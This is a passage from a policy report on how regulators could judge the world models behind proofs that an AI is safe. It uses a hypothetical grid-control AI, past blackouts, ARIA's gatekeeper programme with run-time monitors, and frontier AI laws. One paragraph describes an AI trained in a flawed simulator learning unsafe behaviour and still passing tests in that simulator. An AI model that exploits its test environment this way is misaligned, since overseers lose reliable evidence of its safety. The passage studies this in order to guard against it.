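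Spain had a similar problem. Before each day, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculates which plants it needs for a secure supply. Its report *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that these calculations always assumed every generator complied with the rules. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, but the European panel also found that many relay settings diverged from the requirements. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Several large conventional generators also provided less voltage control than expected under the rules.

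After the blackout, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Existing models could therefore capture the physics, and the weakness of the earlier calculations was their assumptions about the plants. This is encouraging for the grid AI, because an engineer can check such assumptions by visiting a plant and reading its relay settings. Checking forty plants might take a few months, whereas ruling out the same errors by testing could take centuries.

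Where a setting is still unknown, the model can allow a range of values. Albustami and Taha built a method that does this and identifies the plants whose data are too poor for a conclusion. In tests on four standard networks and an artificial one with 2,000 nodes, no plant that the method classified as safe disconnected within the period it covered. The tests are good evidence that the calculation works, but they compared the method with detailed simulations, not with a real grid, so the regulator would still need recordings to validate the underlying model.

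### The world model, part by part

These cases let the regulator judge the developer's world model in four parts. All the ratings below are judgements.

| Part | Verification | Validation | Applicability with the AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and transformers | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Generators, relays and equipment failure | Fair | Weak until someone inspects the settings | Doubtful, because the AI changes its orders every second |
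| Weather and demand | Fair | Good on ordinary days, weak in rare conditions | Doubtful, because customers may respond to the AI's prices |
| Operators and attackers | Fair | Some records of operators, very few of attackers | Weak |

The AI does not change the physical laws that govern lines and transformers. Engineers can check the code that models this equipment against problems with known solutions and compare its predictions with measurements every day.

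Generators and relays get a fair rating for verification because each manufacturer supplies its own model, often as software that others cannot read. The regulator would ask for bench tests of each common type under rapid commands, since past recordings contain nothing similar. Equipment failure needs separate evidence. The McNary generators disconnected because of a malfunction, so the model must allow for several machines at one site failing together as well as independently.

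Demand is hard to model because a model can predict the total well and still misjudge how customers' equipment reacts to a disturbance, as in 1996. Rooftop solar panels add to the difficulty. In the minute before the Iberian cascade, net demand on Spain's local networks rose by roughly 317 megawatts, partly because small solar systems switched themselves off in response to high voltage. Neither the national operator nor the local ones could see most of these systems. According to Digital Substation, the main grid also had too few synchronised high-speed instruments for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. A developer cannot validate a model against events that nobody recorded, so new instruments may help the application more than new proofs.

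The model must include operators because their sensible actions can have harmful side effects. In Spain, operators reconnected lines and reduced exports, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low, and had no time to switch them back on by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise. The model should therefore allow any order that operators may give under the operating rules, without assigning probabilities.

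Records cannot show what an attacker will do next, so the cautious assumption is that an attacker can make a hacked device do anything it is physically capable of. If attackers could hack every battery and charger at once, no proof would hold under that assumption. The developer would have to limit the devices physically or prove that the software blocks commands from outsiders.

Like NASA, the regulator does not add up the ratings, because a wrong relay setting can start a cascade however good the equations for the lines are. On this evidence, the regulator would refuse the version with the proof alone. It could approve the first two stages of the other version now, and the third after the inspections and tests.

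### How the kinds of world model compare

The developer can choose among several kinds of world model, from an unreadable simulator to a model derived from physics. The comparison below applies the same criteria to each. It again relies on judgement, because the scale of world models proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues does not determine the result.

| | Black-box simulator | Learned causal model | Expert-audited model | Physics-derived model |
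|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Engineers can test the software but not read what it has learned | Engineers can read each proposed cause, if there are not too many | Engineers can read and test every part | A proof also links the model to physical laws |
| Validation | Good on ordinary days; few cascades to learn from | The same, but engineers can also test single causes | Depends on whether the settings match the equipment | Very good for lines; physics does not supply relay settings |
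| Applicability with the AI in charge | Weak | Fair if the causes are right | Fair after bench tests and trials | Strong for lines, none for people |
| Cautious ranges for a proof | Hard to justify | Possible, if the true cause is among those proposed | Possible, from measured limits | Strong for the parts it covers |
| Best use in this application | Finding hazards | Finding missing causes | The main model | Lines and transformers within the main model |

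The expert-audited model is the best choice for the main model, but only by a modest margin. The western utilities supplied the data for the 1996 model themselves, and the model still failed badly. Auditing the equations would not have helped much with a missing control system or a wrong setting, so the auditors have to inspect the equipment too.

Although a black-box simulator ranks low on the scale, it has an advantage here because it learns from measurements of what plants did, not from what their owners reported. If a plant has repeatedly disconnected at 425 kilovolts, the simulator may predict this even though the official record lists 440. The developer could run the simulator alongside the audited model and investigate every large disagreement. The simulator's predictions would not need to be credible enough for a proof, because an engineer could check each one at the plant.

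The learned causal model is the hardest to rate. It could include explanations that engineers had not considered, such as a shared software fault in one brand of inverter. It could also represent a correlation as a cause, and recordings from human-run grids may not contain enough variety for engineers to tell the two apart. The trials would help because the AI deliberately changes its orders during them and engineers can see what follows.

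### When the world is a processor

The same file would look very different for a firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a power station's network. The question could be whether the firewall will ever let through a message that its rules forbid. Influence and consequence could both be high again, but the world model would mainly have to describe a processor, its memory and the messages that arrive.

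Every message a firewall receives is a string of ones and zeros, so a model that allows all possible strings will include whatever an attacker sends. That model can still support a useful proof, because the firewall program can reject any message it does not recognise, but nothing can be proved about the grid from a model that allows everything.

The processor is also easier to test than a region. If engineers compare a formal model of the chip with a real chip on a million random instructions per second and find no mismatch in fifty minutes, they can say with 95% confidence that the two differ on fewer than one random instruction in a billion. Chips of one design are nearly identical, so the result applies to other chips far better than a test of one region applies to its neighbour. Random tests can still miss the rare instruction that an attacker would choose, and the seL4 kernel's proofs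 do not cover timing leaks. Even a perfect firewall would not stop an attacker from using a stolen password. If the regulator asked whether attackers could black out the region, the world model would have to include people and the grid again.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

ARIA's programme has moved from physical systems towards software of this kind. In the original thesis, Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that would let an AI act only within limits that a proof had established. The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped success would convince the main developers and governments to use powerful AI only inside such safeguards.

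The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected none of the teams applying for the strand's second phase. The £18 million went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall, because power grids and water systems now use the internet for messages that once travelled on dedicated wires.

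In 2026 ARIA shifted the applications strand towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. Ammann became director and Dalrymple became an adviser. A new call for proposals offered funding to teams that build and verify security-critical components and to teams that attack them.

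ARIA and its directors gave several reasons. AI had advanced faster than they expected. The programme had also assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which turned out to be false. Ammann thought countries were less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so she put more weight on making society resilient. AI was also getting better at cyberattacks, which made defence urgent. Dalrymple added that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and the programme wanted results sooner.

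None of these reasons is a finding that models of physical systems fail. The preference for fast feedback fits the fact that testing a chip takes an hour and testing a grid takes years, but a model that takes years to test could still pass. By dropping the second round, ARIA also gave up a chance to learn how well such models work in practice.

The revised thesis still includes physical systems, with energy dispatch and grid modelling among the possible later applications. It describes a design in which a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller are certified together. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

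## Who could apply such a test to AI developers

The regulator in the grid example could inspect relay settings, choose the test disturbances and refuse the application. It is less clear who could exercise similar powers over a real AI developer. Current AI laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk, and contain little about how far to trust the world models behind their safety claims.

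### What AI laws require at the end of 2026

Three American states regulate developers of the most advanced AI. California's law came first and imposes duties of disclosure, reporting and transparency (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's amended law closely resembles it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois went further and required an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU has its AI Act and a code of practice that helps developers comply with it.

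| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Criteria for the models or simulations behind a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None required | None, though a new state office may add reporting rules |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | None |
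| EU code of practice | Voluntary; enforcement of the rules behind it began in August 2026 | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | General scientific standards for evaluating AI models |

All three state laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a policy database, lists ten subjects for the framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but not how to judge a simulation. The list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical.

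These laws might not cover the grid AI. They apply to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and a specialised controller would probably need far fewer. They also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the AI must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight. A blackout that killed sixty people because of a wrong relay setting in the world model would probably not qualify.

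Where the laws do apply, a state's attorney general could use them to challenge a weak world model indirectly. The laws ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could argue that advertising a proved risk figure is unreasonable when nobody has validated the world model behind it. But this challenge could come only after the developer had made the claim, and perhaps after people had relied on it.

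The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may not test whether a world model is credible. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework. If that framework sets no standard for simulations, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose simulations are worthless. The Act also requires the auditor to have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models, but not in power grids or whatever else a world model describes.

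The EU code comes closer to a test of credibility. It is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists simulations among the methods for analysing risks. A template that the evaluation group METR (2025) based on the code applies three scientific standards to evaluations, namely internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three and a fourth when no standards for such evaluations existed.

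External validity means that a result holds outside the test, which is close to what engineers call validation and applicability. A reviewer could reasonably demand it of a world model too. However, the code's safety rules are for providers of general-purpose models and not for AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code. Developers also write and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk.

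In Europe, the grid AI would more likely come under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI, which cover critical infrastructure. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Proposals aimed at world models

Zhang and colleagues argue in Stanford HAI's July brief that world models give governments something new to regulate. Rules for chatbots mostly cover content, and rules for AI agents mostly cover what the agent may do. With a world model, a government also has to ask whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use. If a model understates how easily cars skid in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and then pass a test in the same model. The grid developer runs the same risk by training a controller in a world model and then proving it safe there.

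The brief recommends stricter safeguards the closer a system comes to safety-critical simulation or physical action. The safeguards should depend on where people use the system rather than on its type, because developers can easily game or outgrow thresholds set for each type. Scenery that a model produces for a film only has to look convincing, but if an engineer uses the same model to test a robot, its physics has to be right.

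Under the brief's proposal, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop shared evaluation methods, and the agencies for each sector would define the operating conditions and what companies must report. For the power grid, NIST might specify how to measure a model's error in rare events, while the energy regulator decided which disturbances to include. Zhang and colleagues want governments to fund this work as research, because they think the science for rigorous audits does not exist yet.

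Governments could also use their power as customers. An agency that buys a self-driving shuttle can hardly stage every dangerous situation on a road, so it needs a simulator, and the most useful one often belongs to the vendor. Unless the agency can examine that simulator or use an independently validated alternative, it depends on the vendor both to build the shuttle and to judge it. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Amy Zegart, a co-author of the brief, proposes that every government purchase of this kind require independent testing, access to the simulation and real-world validation. This is a good idea that needs no new regulator, but it covers only what governments buy, so a private grid company could buy the same AI without any of these conditions.

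In a July post prompted by the brief, a legal scholar turns its idea into a condition of trust. According to Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, whoever deploys a system that was trained, tested or guided in a learned environment must first establish that the environment is valid for the intended use. The duty applies once the system controls physical equipment, informs a safety decision or helps justify a certificate that others rely on. The grid AI would meet all three conditions.

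This is much like the rule in M15, the guideline for drug models, that results become evidence only after someone has assessed the model. But the post puts the duty on the deployer, which for the grid AI would be the grid operator. That makes sense because the operator knows the local equipment, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model. The post also includes useful questions, such as where the model stops being reliable and who can halt deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. Its claim that its principles settle which evidence suffices seems too strong, because they specify what to measure, such as physical validity and transfer to real conditions, but not how good the results have to be.

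### What a workable review needs

The reviewer and the developer have to agree on the context of use before the tests. The state laws require a developer to publish a model's intended uses, but allow it to wait until the day of release, when it is too late for a reviewer to influence the tests. The FDA's practice of discussing a plan early would suit the grid better, because the regulator could insist on tests of summer nights and double outages before the developer had spent money on easier cases.

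The reviewer also needs access to the model and to the tests it failed. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a validation study by luck. If the developer runs twenty independent studies and submits only the best, the chance that the model passes at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reviewer who sees all twenty studies will notice the failures.

Developers will object that full access exposes trade secrets, and a detailed grid model could also help an attacker. Barbedienne and colleagues note that vehicle suppliers often protect their know-how by exchanging models in a compiled format. This is not enough for an audit, because the recipient can run the model but can't read its assumptions. Illinois has a better compromise. Its auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read on its premises and forbid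 copying. The EU code takes a similar approach to AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), external evaluators should get adequate access, for example to a model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. For a world model, the equivalent would be access to its equations or weights, its calibration data and a full log of its tests.

Independence matters because a supplier's own account of a model can be wrong even when the supplier is honest. Barbedienne and colleagues examined two frameworks that carmakers and suppliers use to judge simulations. One is a questionnaire that sets a minimum score in each of five areas, based partly on how critical the simulation is. The team found both frameworks "largely declarative" because the frameworks rely on what suppliers report about themselves and provide few ways to check it. Several members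 of the team work at IRT SystemX, which published the questionnaire, so they were criticising their own employer's method. The team considers the EU's rules for driverless vehicles a useful baseline, but general and qualitative.

Power plants have the same problem. When NERC compared owners' reports with planners' models, only 37% of plants had a matching high-voltage threshold. A small inspection can show whether declarations are generally reliable. If 63% of the thresholds in a large group of plants were wrong, checking five plants at random would have an over 99% chance of finding at least one error. But if only four plants out of forty had a wrong setting, an inspector who visited ten at random would miss all four about 30% of the time. A reviewer can therefore use a sample to decide whether to trust a supplier's paperwork, but should inspect every setting that could start a cascade.

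Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The HAI brief adds that someone independent should also set the test conditions. Otherwise, even an honest reviewer may confirm only that the model works in situations the developer selected.

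Finally, someone has to decide when a change calls for a new assessment. The state laws require a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer's own framework defines "substantially". The EU code requires lighter evaluations at set points during a model's life and a full assessment in certain circumstances, without repeating parts that are still appropriate. Both approaches are mainly about changes to the AI. A world model can also become wrong because the world changes. For the grid, the regulator and developer might agree on these triggers:

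| Change | New evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the grid AI | A new proof, and tests in the states that the new version tends to reach |
| The developer recalibrates the world model or makes it faster | New code checks, validation and proof |
| A plant replaces its relays or inverters | An inspection, and a new proof if the settings fall outside the model's range |
| The AI takes over a larger area | Local data, and a new judgement of applicability |
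| The grid does something the model excludes | An explanation and a corrected model before anyone relies on the proof again |

If forty plants each change a setting once every five years, the region has eight changes a year. A full review after each one would be impractical. A cautious model helps because the proof still holds if the new setting falls within the model's range.

### Which institution should do it

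Sector regulators are the most natural choice to apply the test to the grid AI. They know the equipment, hold records of past failures, and may already have the power to refuse an application. Their main weakness is that few of their engineers are likely to have examined a machine-checked proof or a learned simulator. Relying on them would also leave gaps, because a developer may sell one world model for warehouses, hospitals and roads, and some uses have no safety regulator.

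A standard for all sectors would save each regulator from inventing its own terms and methods. V&V 40, which began with medical devices and now shapes the rules for medicines, is a good precedent. A standard could also gain force without new legislation. The three state laws already require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the EU code allows reliance on international ones. If a developer's framework adopted a standard for world models, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer followed it. But a general standard cannot determine how much overvoltage a particular region can withstand.

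In the remaining option, developers write safety cases and outside reviewers judge them. This suits new technology, because the developer can present whatever argument fits the system, and it could cover uses that no sector regulator oversees. Some American legislators favour a version of this. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan federal draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. Licensing could keep out incompetent reviewers, but developers might still choose the most lenient one.

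For physical systems, the best arrangement is probably for the sector regulator to decide, using a common standard and a safety case that outside experts have reviewed. Leaving the decision to the outside reviewers would be riskier, because they don't answer to the people who would lose power in a blackout. Where no sector regulator exists, relying on licensed reviewers would be better than taking the developer's word.

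Any of these institutions would need many more experts. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Even so, they supported a proposal to expand the EU's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

### Whether to fix thresholds now

The HAI brief calls a rigid set of rules for world models "premature and ill-conceived", and the Stanford Law School post agrees. World models are changing quickly, their functions overlap, and nobody has settled how to evaluate them. A bad threshold could also do harm. If a law required a correlation of 0.95 with real results, developers would optimise for correlation, and a model could reach 0.95 while smoothing over the sudden failures that matter most for safety. Legislators might then take years to correct the threshold.

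Commercial interests are a reason for some caution about this advice. HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google. Both companies might prefer flexible rules, as might World Labs, co-author Fei-Fei Li's company. HAI says its funders do not influence its findings, and the argument is good whoever makes it. But the law school post is not independent support, because its author wrote it in response to the brief.

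Without thresholds, though, weak models can pass. The applicant proposes how much evidence is enough, and a regulator with no set minimum has to win the argument again in each case, often against a company with more experts. Waiting for better science may also take longer than it should, because developers have little reason to fund better measurements until someone requires them. Zegart warns that changing course will become much harder once companies and armies have built proprietary models into their operations.

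The case against fixed thresholds is convincing for universal accuracy figures, but much less so for rules about procedure. A regulator can already require developers to register the context of use, disclose failed tests and accept outside reviewers, and none of these rules depends on how world models develop. It can also forbid developers to advertise a proved risk of one in a million when, given doubt about the model, the real figure is nearer one in a thousand. Before the tests, it can set an accuracy limit for each application based on how much error that system can tolerate.

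A sector that adopts a general figure can give it an expiry date. The chairs of the EU code recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. On such a schedule, a wrong threshold would not have to stay in force for long.
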